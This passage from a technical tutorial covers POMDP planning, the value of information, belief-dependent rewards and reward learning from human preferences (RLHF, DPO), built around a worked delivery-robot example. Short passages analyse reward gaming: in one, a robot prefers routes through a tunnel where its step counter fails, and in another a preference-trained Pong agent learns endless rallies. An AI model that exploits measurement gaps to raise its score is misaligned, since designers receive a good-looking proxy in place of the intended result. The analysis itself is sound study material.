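Each column of costs is a straight line in $p$. The same is true of any complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible observation, because the plan has a fixed expected cost in each hidden state and the belief only averages those costs. The lowest achievable cost is therefore the lower edge of a set of straight lines, which here has corners at $p = 1/15$ and $p = 2/3$. For rewards, the highest achievable value is the upper edge, which is *piecewise linear* and *convex*. Convex means that it bends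 upwards, so it is highest where the agent is nearly certain. With more hidden states the lines become planes, and planners store each one as a list of numbers called an *alpha vector*.

The *value of information* is how much the expected cost would fall if the robot learned the answer without using any steps. It is $15p$ for $p$ up to 1/6 and $3 - 3p$ beyond that. It peaks at 2.5 steps when $p = 1/6$, where the two routes have the same expected cost. At $p = 0.1$, the information saves 1.5 steps on average and checking takes 1 step, so checking saves half a step overall.

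*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) defines the value of information more generally as the value of the best policy that uses the agent's observations minus the value of the best policy that ignores them. This difference is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, because the value function is convex and the updated beliefs average out to the belief the agent would have had without looking. Free information therefore cannot hurt an agent that maximises expected return.

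Information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. If the camera is right with probability $a$, checking first at $p = 0.1$ takes an expected $7.5 - 4.2a$ steps, so it is worthwhile only if $a$ exceeds about 0.88. If $a$ is below about 0.64, even a report of "blocked" leaves the robot's belief that the bridge is blocked under 1/6, so the robot should cross whatever the camera reports. The information then has no value, even though it makes the robot better informed. Laouar and colleagues make a similar objection to planners that seek out whatever reduces uncertainty most.

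In a longer task, an agent may choose an action with a lower expected immediate reward in order to learn from it. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studies a gambler with two coins who receives a reward of 1 for each win. Suppose the first coin wins half the time, and the second wins either 70% or 30% of the time. The gambler believes with probability 0.45 that the second coin is the 70% kind, so its chance of winning is 0.48. For a single toss, the first coin is better. With two tosses, the gambler should start with the second coin and switch to the first if it loses. This gives 1.01 wins on average, compared with 1.00 from tossing the first coin twice. The objective includes no separate reward for learning, but starting with the second coin increases the expected number of wins because the gambler can use the result to choose the next toss.

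### How hard is it to find the best policy?

A five-step plan with two possible observations at each step has 31 decision points. With two actions available at each point, there are more than two billion plans. Most are useless, such as raising the camera and then ignoring the picture. Exact algorithms discard any plan that is not the best at any belief, but in the worst case the problem is still intractable.

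Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that when an agent cannot see the state, deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This assumes that the agent knows the whole model and that the number of steps counts towards the size of the problem. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for them. If the agent sees the state, the same question takes only polynomial time.

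Finding the best policy is hard partly because it may be too large to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* restricts the search to policies with a short description. This lowers the complexity to NP^PP, but the problem is still hard because even calculating the expected reward of one small policy is PP-complete, and the class PP lies between NP and PSPACE.

With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Madani et al. prove this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, then extend the result to whether some policy exceeds a given discounted, undiscounted or average reward. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that this holds even for an agent that observes nothing. An agent can have infinitely many beliefs about finitely many states, so a search may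 have to go through infinitely many plans.

Under discounting, an algorithm can find a *near*-optimal policy, although *Decision-Theoretic Planning* also calls this problem undecidable. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards no larger than 1 in size, everything after step 150 contributes less than 0.01 to the return. An algorithm can, at least in principle, solve the 150-step problem exactly and come that close to the optimum. By calculating the best value accurately enough, it can also settle the threshold question, unless that value exactly equals the threshold. Without discounting there is no such cut-off, and in general no algorithm can find even an approximate answer.

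For some goals without a time limit, an algorithm can still decide whether a suitable policy exists. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) studies rules about endless behaviour, such as "return to the depot again and again". Deciding whether some finite-memory policy satisfies such a rule with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so the algorithm may take exponential time.

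| Question about a known POMDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Reach a given expected reward in a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, using only small policies | NP^PP-complete |
| Exceed a given reward or success probability, no time limit | Undecidable |
| Come within a chosen error of the best discounted reward | Decidable |
| Satisfy an ω-regular rule with probability 1, finite memory | EXPTIME-complete |

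### What the approximations give up

*Point-based* planners look for good plans only at a sample of beliefs, and keep at most one alpha vector for each. They can miss a plan that is best only between the sampled points. If a planner for the delivery sampled only $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.9$, it would find the bridge and road plans but not the plan of checking first. At $p = 0.1$, the robot would then take 3.8 steps instead of 3.3.

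Other planners search forward from the current belief. With 4 actions and 10 observations, there are about 100 million possible histories of five steps, but only 1,024 if the planner ignores the observations. Laouar and colleagues have their planner ignore them wherever this lowers the estimated value by no more than a chosen fraction $\kappa$. On several benchmarks it did better than existing planners, because it could look further ahead in the same time. The loss is at most

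$$\kappa\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

over $d$ steps. This is a loose guarantee. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and a long horizon, a $\kappa$ of only 1% allows a loss of up to a fifth of the largest possible value.

An agent that doesn't know the model cannot calculate a belief. It can instead treat a window of its last few actions and observations as the state and apply ordinary reinforcement learning. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) proves that the error this causes falls exponentially with the length of the window if the problem has a property called *filter stability*. Filter stability means that if two agents start with different beliefs and then see the same things, each update brings their beliefs closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so old information loses its importance.

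The delivery does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the camera stands four steps before the depot. The bridge's status doesn't change on the way and the robot learns nothing more about it, so two robots with different beliefs about the bridge after the camera still differ just as much at the depot. A robot that remembers only its last three steps has forgotten the picture by the time it needs it, and a slightly longer window would solve the problem completely. Recurrent neural networks learn what to remember and often work well, but Anjarlekar and colleagues note that they lack rigorous guarantees.

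### Rewarding certainty itself

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to find something out without knowing how the answer will be used. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a surveillance system that tracks people so that a human operator can decide how to respond. The model doesn't include the operator's decision, so the information has no use within the model.

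A reward on states cannot pay for knowledge directly. If a state reward is worth $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$ before an observation, it is worth the same on average afterwards, because the updated beliefs average out to the old one. To get around this, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, let the reward be any function $\rho(b,a)$ of the belief. Problems with such rewards are known as *ρ-POMDPs*. A common choice is the negative of the entropy

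$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\ln b(s),$$

which is zero when the agent is certain and largest when all states are equally likely.

Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to some other end, so a properly stated problem would never need to reward information itself. They reply that designers often choose to separate gathering information from using it, for example when they send a robot to explore an area without knowing what it will find. The objection is more convincing in cases such as medical diagnosis, where the designer can add a final action, "state the diagnosis", and reward it if the diagnosis is correct.

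Adding a guess in this way can turn a reward on states into a reward for certainty. Suppose an agent may guess at each step whether the bridge is blocked and earns 1 if it is right. With belief $p$ it earns $\max(p, 1-p)$ on average, which is 0.9 at $p = 0.1$ and 1 after a perfect check. Satsangi and colleagues prove that every ρ-POMDP with a piecewise-linear convex reward is equivalent to an ordinary POMDP with added guesses, and vice versa. Entropy is curved, but straight pieces can approximate it with a bounded error. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) derives the error from using a simple reward for correct guesses.

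Because a convex $\rho$ also gives a convex value function, planners for ordinary POMDPs need only small changes. The number of actions can still be a problem. A system that can run 3 of 20 cameras at a time has 1,140 choices at every step. Satsangi and colleagues choose the cameras one by one, always adding the most useful one left. They bound the error when each extra camera adds less than the one before. On data from a shopping mall, this performed about as well as existing methods with a fraction of the computation.

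### How much should certainty count?

When an agent is rewarded for gaining information as well as for doing its task, the designer must choose a weight $w$ for the information. Suppose the delivery robot subtracts $w$ times its information gain, the expected fall in entropy, from its costs. With $w = 1$ it checks whenever $p$ is between about 0.053 and 0.82, compared with 0.067 and 0.667 without the bonus. At $p = 0.06$ it therefore checks and takes 3.18 steps on average, while crossing without checking would take 3.08, so the bonus makes the policy worse if the designer cares only about steps.

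*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, July 2026) proposes a way to avoid choosing the weight. In *active inference*, a theory that treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference, agents minimise *expected free energy*. This is a measure of how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones, minus the expected information gain. Cooper and Velasquez prove that minimising it gives the same policy as a ρ-POMDP that adds the information gain to the reward with a weight of 1.

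The theorem assumes a finite number of steps and no discounting. Observing must not change the hidden state, so the theorem covers inspecting a machine from outside but not drilling into it. In the basic version, the agent makes any number of observations and then commits to one final action, such as a route. An extension lets the agent move around between observations, as long as this doesn't change the hidden state either. Information must be measured in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms.

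The proof only requires changing the sign of the recursive formula for expected free energy, which gives the Bellman equation of the ρ-POMDP term by term. Whether the weight of 1 has any special status is more debatable. In active inference, preferences are logarithms of probabilities, so they are also in nats. Cooper and Velasquez instead use ordinary rewards, which can be in any unit. If each step counted as ten seconds instead of one unit, the best policy in an ordinary POMDP would stay the same, but with $w = 1$ the range in which the robot checks would shrink to between 0.065 and 0.69. Choosing the reward's unit therefore has the same effect as choosing the weight.

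(*Information-directed sampling* does not have this problem. The version that Hirling and colleagues study picks the policy with the lowest ratio between a power of its expected immediate loss and a power of a measure of information, and multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy that is.)

The experiments compared planners that look equally far ahead and differ only in $w$. Each cell shows the success rate or accuracy, where reported, and the average reward.

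| Task | No bonus | $w = 1$ | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 4 conditions | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 ($w = 100$) |
| Finding the best of 4 levers | 69.6%, 5.65 | 87.3%, 6.27 | 99.8%, 3.78 ($w = 100$) |
| Collecting good rocks, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 ($w = 5$) |
| Inspecting 8 components | 73.0%, −17.85 | 87.9%, −20.60 | 94.9%, −22.82 ($w = 5$) |
| Inspecting 16 components | 78.2%, −46.09 | 86.1%, −45.71 | 91.4%, −43.51 ($w = 5$) |

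A bonus for information can raise the reward from the task itself because these planners look only a few steps ahead, two or three in the first two tasks, and so miss benefits that come later. A planner that could plan to the end of the task would already give information its full value, and no bonus could improve its expected reward. The weight of 1 is therefore best understood as a rule of thumb for short-horizon planners. It was a sensible default in these tasks, though a weight of 5 gave more reward in two of them and leaving out the bonus gave more in another.

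Other tests by Cooper and Velasquez are less favourable. In 100 random problems with two hidden states, a weight of 1 was close to the best for reward in only 9% of cases when the planner looked one step ahead, and in 32% when it looked three steps ahead. Discounting also reduces the benefit. In the diagnosis task, the gain in success rate fell from 7.8 percentage points without discounting to 1.0 at $\gamma = 0.95$, and the bonus was slightly harmful at $\gamma = 0.9$.

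### Rewarding what the sensors report

The reward in a POMDP normally depends on the true state, even though the agent cannot see it. Someone has to compute that reward during training, and often the only data available are the observations. The designer then uses a reward $r(o)$ on observations instead. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes that one can trivially rewrite this as a reward on states, by averaging over what the agent might observe:

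$$\tilde R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_o O(o \mid s',a)\, r(o).$$

So the algorithms work as before. The trouble is that $\tilde R$ may not be the reward the designer had in mind.

Suppose again that a blocked trip takes 40 steps, so taking the bridge averages 5.8 steps, and that the robot cannot check whether the bridge is blocked. The designer gives a penalty of 1 for every step that a step counter registers, but half of the blocked route runs through a tunnel where the counter doesn't work.

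| Route | True expected steps | Expected steps on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5.8 | $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.8$ |
| Road | 5 | 5 |

A robot that minimises the counted cost will choose the bridge, even though the road has the lower true cost. A better model of the world would not correct this. The robot can predict correctly that the blocked route takes 40 steps and still choose the bridge, because its objective leaves out 20 of them. It would also prefer a third route of 9 steps with 7 of them in the tunnel, because only 2 would be counted.

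Random errors are much less harmful. If the counter missed each step with probability 0.2 everywhere, every expected count would be 80% of the true one and the ranking would stay the same. In general, the two objectives agree whenever replacing the intended reward with $\tilde R$ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the gambler's coins example, the two rewards are equal because the observation, a win or a loss, is itself what the gambler cares about. Problems arise when the error depends on where the agent goes or what it does, because the agent can then improve its score by choosing situations in which the sensors are wrong.

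A designer who knows how the counter fails can charge the robot for its expected true steps given everything it has observed, which is the reward of the belief MDP. The robot then takes the road. But if the designer's model treats the counter as accurate, the calculated belief will contain the counter's error, and so will the reward. (When the observer is a person who judges the agent from partial information, the same difficulty returns in another form, which a later section takes up.)

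### From expected returns to whole distributions

All of these methods compare plans by their average return. In *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty*, Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2026) keep the full distribution of returns for each belief. They replace the alpha vector, which stores one average return per hidden state, with a *psi vector*, which stores one distribution per hidden state. To evaluate a plan, the agent mixes these distributions, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that state.

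The psi vector for the plan that checks the bridge first contains "always 3 steps" if the bridge is clear and "always 6 steps" if it is blocked. At $p = 0.1$, the robot takes 3 steps with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. Without the check, the bridge takes 2 steps or 20 with the same probabilities. Checking lowers the average and removes most of the risk, but a robot that optimised only for its worst 10% of trips would still take the road, which takes 5 steps instead of 6.

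Preuett and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, the distributional version of the Bellman procedure is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Their proof of convergence to the best policy assumes that only one policy is best, because the procedure may keep switching between policies with the same average return but different distributions. Under that assumption, a finite set of psi vectors is enough to represent the optimal distributions, but only for an agent that chooses by average return, which is linear in the belief, unlike most risk measures.

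They tested the method on two small problems, a grid with a locked door and a two-state problem with a noisy sensor. It closely matched the values from ordinary point-based planning and took the same number of rounds, but each round was slower because it had to update whole distributions. The method describes the risks of the chosen plan but does not yet use them to choose it. An agent that minimised static CVaR would need to track its remaining allowance as well as its belief, and if it could not observe its own costs, it would also need a belief about the allowance.

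## How is an objective learned from people's preferences?

For all the objectives so far, someone has to write down the rewards, costs or limits. That is easy when a robot has to deliver a parcel in few steps, but harder when it has to clean a table or scramble an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot can often score well on a rough approximation of that function without doing what the designer wanted. A person could instead demonstrate the task and let an algorithm infer the reward, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. But people can't easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a non-human shape.

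People can often recognise good behaviour when they see it, but training may take thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and reward by hand. The practical solution is to ask people for a small number of judgements, fit a function that predicts them, and use it to supply the rewards.

Researchers developed this idea around 2011 and 2012. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked for preferences between whole trajectories, and in 2012 they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli compared short segments, but tested their method on simulated judgements. Fürnkranz and others gave a formal framework for learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. By 2017 the field was known as *preference-based reinforcement learning*, and Christian Wirth and others had surveyed it. Christiano and colleagues then replaced the hand-coded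 features with neural networks and used real people's judgements on much harder tasks.

### Fitting a reward to choices

The standard method repeats four steps.

1. The agent follows its current policy and produces trajectories.
2. A person sees two short segments and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. An algorithm fits a reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ to all the answers so far.
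4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using $\hat r$ as the reward.

Fitting requires a model of how people choose. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the sum of $\hat r$ over segment $\tau$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_1) - \hat R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

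A difference in chess ratings predicts the chance of a win in the same way. If a delivery's score is minus its number of steps, a 2-step trip scores 3 more than a 5-step trip, so a person prefers it with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$. Trips of 5 and 6 steps differ by only 1, so the person prefers the shorter one with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$.

*Maximum likelihood* chooses the reward function under which the observed answers are most probable. This is the same as minimising the loss

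$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,y)} \Big[y \ln P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + (1-y)\ln P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\Big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. If people choose one trip over another in a fraction $f$ of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the difference in scores is $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$. For $f = 0.953$ this is 3, as it should be. If everyone chooses the same trip, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows without limit, so in practice the fit needs some penalty on extreme values.

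Because $\hat r$ scores single steps, it can also be used to score trips that nobody has compared. A robot that has learned from short segments that each step scores $-1$ can calculate that a blocked 20-step trip scores $-20$.

### What a few hundred comparisons can teach

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. They fitted several reward networks at once and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the plain model implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference between two clips grows.

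The researchers hid the real reward from the agent and used it only to score the result. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people saw less than 1% of the agent's experience. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the differences between individual tasks are uncertain.

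They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. As a policy improves, its occupancy measure changes, and a reward fitted to early behaviour may be inaccurate for the states that the agent visits later. People therefore have to keep making comparisons during training.

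Comparisons also worked much better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, even when a computer supplied both without error, probably because the rewards varied a lot in size and were therefore hard to predict.

The method has changed little since. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use the same model and loss, but also plan the agent's actions so that it visits places where the learned reward is uncertain. On simulated manipulation tasks, their method needed less experience on average than earlier methods, although all the answers were generated from the true reward rather than given by people.

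### Staying close to a reference model

For language models, people usually compare two whole responses to the same prompt. Training then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the *reference model*, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

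Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy for this objective, a result that was already known. For a fixed prompt:

1. Define a candidate policy
$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$
where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$.
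3. Substituting this into the objective leaves $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.
4. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, provided that the model can represent it.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes each route half the time. With the original expected costs of 3.8 and 5 steps, the best policy takes the bridge with probability $\sigma(1.2/\beta)$, which is 0.53 for $\beta = 10$, 0.77 for $\beta = 1$ and almost 1 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy takes the bridge only 10% of the time, the probability for $\beta = 1$ falls to 0.27. If the reference policy never takes the bridge, the new policy won't either, however large the reward. The best policy here almost always randomises, which an agent that maximises expected return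 alone never needs to do.

### Direct preference optimisation

The formula in step 2 expresses the reward in terms of its best policy. Rafailov and colleagues use this formula to skip the reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes several assumptions at different points.

1. Write the unknown true reward as $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z(x)$. This requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero.
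2. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two responses to the same prompt matters, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ cancels. That is essential, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and far too expensive to compute. The step assumes that people really do choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes.
3. Replace $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and fit it to the choices by maximum likelihood. Let $g_\theta(y)$ be the value of $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for response $y$, which is positive if training has made that response more likely. With $y_w$ for the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is
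$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$
The minimum is the optimal policy only if the model is flexible enough to represent that policy and the comparisons cover enough responses to determine it.

The two-stage method first trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the learned reward minus the penalty. DPO trains the policy only to predict people's choices, because the derivation of its loss already solves the reward maximisation mathematically.

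As a result, the penalty may fail to keep the policy near the reference model. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred a quick bridge trip to the road. For any $\beta$, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of taking the bridge approaches 1. A reward model trained on the same comparison could also produce an extreme score, but once that score is fixed, the penalty limits how far the policy moves. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that DPO tends to produce nearly deterministic models.

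They also point out that the theory behind DPO doesn't cover sequential tasks with random transitions. This hardly matters for text, where people judge the response itself, but it does matter for the robot. Suppose a blocked trip takes 40 steps, so the bridge averages 5.8 steps and the road is better. People compare one bridge trip, chosen at random, with one road trip. They prefer the bridge trip $0.9 \times 0.953 = 85.7\%$ of the time, since they practically never prefer a blocked trip. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, DPO therefore learns to take the bridge with probability 0.857, while the optimal probability for the true costs is 0.31. A reward model that had learned the cost of a step would avoid this mistake, because the reinforcement learning stage would average that cost over clear and blocked trips.

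Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of forum posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. People who compared the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In a task where the true reward was known, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so PPO was evidently failing to reach it.

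### How much harder is it to learn from comparisons?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that an agent can learn from comparisons instead of rewards without any extra experience of the environment. This holds even though comparisons seem to carry less information, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out which of two trajectories is better. They put an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps every reward function that fits people's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a trajectory, the interface returns the value these candidates give if they roughly agree. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the trajectory many times with one fixed trajectory, turns the share of wins into a reward, and discards the candidates that don't fit.

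The number of questions doesn't grow with the length of training. It is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\delta^2},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, $\delta$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible differences in score. The slope can be tiny. At a difference of 3 it is 0.045, so $1/\alpha^2$ is about 490. At a difference of 18, between the quickest trip and the 20-step blocked trip, $1/\alpha^2$ is more than $10^{15}$. If people always chose the better trip, however small the difference, the slope would be zero almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify from any number of answers.

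Large differences in score make comparisons less informative because almost everyone gives the same answer. Trips of 5 and 6 steps both beat a 40-step trip almost every time, so comparing them with each other reveals which is better, while comparing each with the 40-step trip doesn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, build an algorithm on this observation. Earlier guarantees for learners that gather comparisons as they train required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of rewards, $R_{\max}$. Their algorithm periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better one, so that the two responses stay close in score. The number of comparisons then grows as $R_{\max}^7$, assuming that preference probabilities are linear in known features.

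In practice the gain was small. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on new prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for the best earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated DPO. The theory's worst case apparently did little harm to the older methods in this experiment. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that the exponential factor disappears if the learner observes rewards.

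Some of the difficulty would remain even if people gave scores instead of comparisons, because they would still judge a whole trajectory at once without indicating which steps were good. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct two-step problems in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs exponentially many samples in the number of reward parameters, $d$. A learner that sees a reward after each step can learn from on the order of $d^2$ samples. They also prove that in a wide class of problems, comparisons between trajectories are statistically as efficient as total rewards.

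Comparisons can be more informative than labels. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an example in which every sample gets the same positive label, so the labels provide no information, but preferences between pairs do. Similarly, marking every completed delivery as a success would not show which deliveries were faster.

### When people give wrong answers

Suppose that 20% of answers get flipped at random. People now appear to choose the 2-step trip over the 5-step trip 77% of the time instead of 95%, which implies a difference of 1.2 instead of 3 under the Bradley-Terry model. They appear to choose the road over a blocked trip 80% of the time, which implies a difference of 1.4, whether the blocked trip takes 20 steps or 40. The random errors preserve the order of the trips but shrink large differences much more than small ones. If a designer fitted a separate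 score to each trip from these answers, the bridge would have an average advantage of $0.9 \times 1.2 - 0.1 \times 1.4 \approx 0.9$ over the road, even though the road is actually better by 0.8 when a blocked trip takes 40 steps.

People's errors are often not random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated people who make more mistakes when two trajectories look alike, when forceful movements make a robot appear unstable, or when the learned rewards are nearly equal. They flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers on three simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs of each. They tested RIME, a leading method for detecting and removing wrong answers that was designed for random errors.

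Some of these error patterns made RIME perform much worse than random errors did, and in most settings methods that didn't try to remove errors outperformed it. On the Walker task, however, errors linked to forceful movements did less damage than random ones, and the gap grew with the error rate. RIME may have struggled because a wrong answer about two similar trajectories looks like an ordinary close call, whereas a wrong answer about two very different ones contradicts the rest of the data.

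A weak preference may also come from lack of attention. If people choose one trip over another 73% of the time, the difference in score could be 1, or it could be 3 with people giving the question a third of their full attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models attention as a factor that multiplies the difference, and finds that for small differences the information in an answer grows with the square of that factor. One careful answer then gives about as much information as nine answers given with a third of the attention, so repeating a question adds little if people don't consider it properly.

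When people differ in reliability, an algorithm can estimate how reliable each one is. Agnihotri does this with answers collected in advance and uses the result as a starting point for learning from rewards. This substantially reduced regret in simple one-step problems.

### Combining preferences with given rewards

Khorasani and colleagues train a policy on both kinds of feedback. In their method, the *Dual-Feedback Actor*, a person compares two actions in the same state, and the model for that choice uses the policy's own probabilities:

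$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)^\alpha}{\pi(a^+\mid s)^\alpha + \pi(a^-\mid s)^\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ (unrelated to the slope above) sets how strongly a difference in the policy's probabilities affects the predicted choice. When rewards are available, the algorithm estimates the long-run value of two actions and labels the one with the higher value as preferred. It then includes these artificial preferences and the human ones in the same loss.

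This approach can handle random outcomes if people judge each action by what it leads to on average. With the original 20-step blockage, such a person would choose the bridge over the road with probability $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$. At $\alpha = 1$, the fitted policy takes the bridge with the same probability. Khorasani and colleagues prove more generally that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the long-run values, minimising the loss gives the same policy as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the objective of the standard algorithm SAC. However, people must judge an action by its average outcome instead of the one that occurred, so they need to know how often the bridge is blocked.

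On six control tasks, the method matched or beat SAC and trained more steadily. The preferences in those tests came from estimated values, which came from the rewards, so the preferences added no information beyond the rewards. The tests support the update rule but don't show that human judgements improve on a given reward. In a grid world with random transitions, where the method had only preferences, it beat methods that fit a reward model and came close to one that knew the true reward.

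Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, also find that preferences can replace rewards. They train one network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from a few comparisons. On navigation and robot control tasks, it performs about as well as networks trained with full rewards. As in most of these experiments, a hidden reward function generated the preferences, so there was certain to be a reward that explained them.

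## What do preferences leave undetermined about the objective?

When one reward function fits every answer people give, others usually fit equally well, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't show which is correct. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*. This can matter when the remaining candidates lead to different best policies, as they sometimes do.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

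Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after an infinite number of comparisons. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare summed rewards, the share who prefer one trajectory to another determines the exact difference between the two returns, because each share corresponds to only one difference. The remaining ambiguity in the reward function depends on which trajectories people compare.

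- If they compare pieces of trajectories of every length, the answers fix the reward for every transition that can happen. Only the rewards for impossible transitions stay open.
- If they compare only whole trajectories from a starting state, the reward may also differ by potential shaping, as long as the potential is the same in all starting states, and by any change to transitions that the agent can never reach.

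None of these changes affects the best policy. In general, a new reward $R'$ has the same optimal actions as $R$ exactly when some table $\Psi$, with one number per state, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

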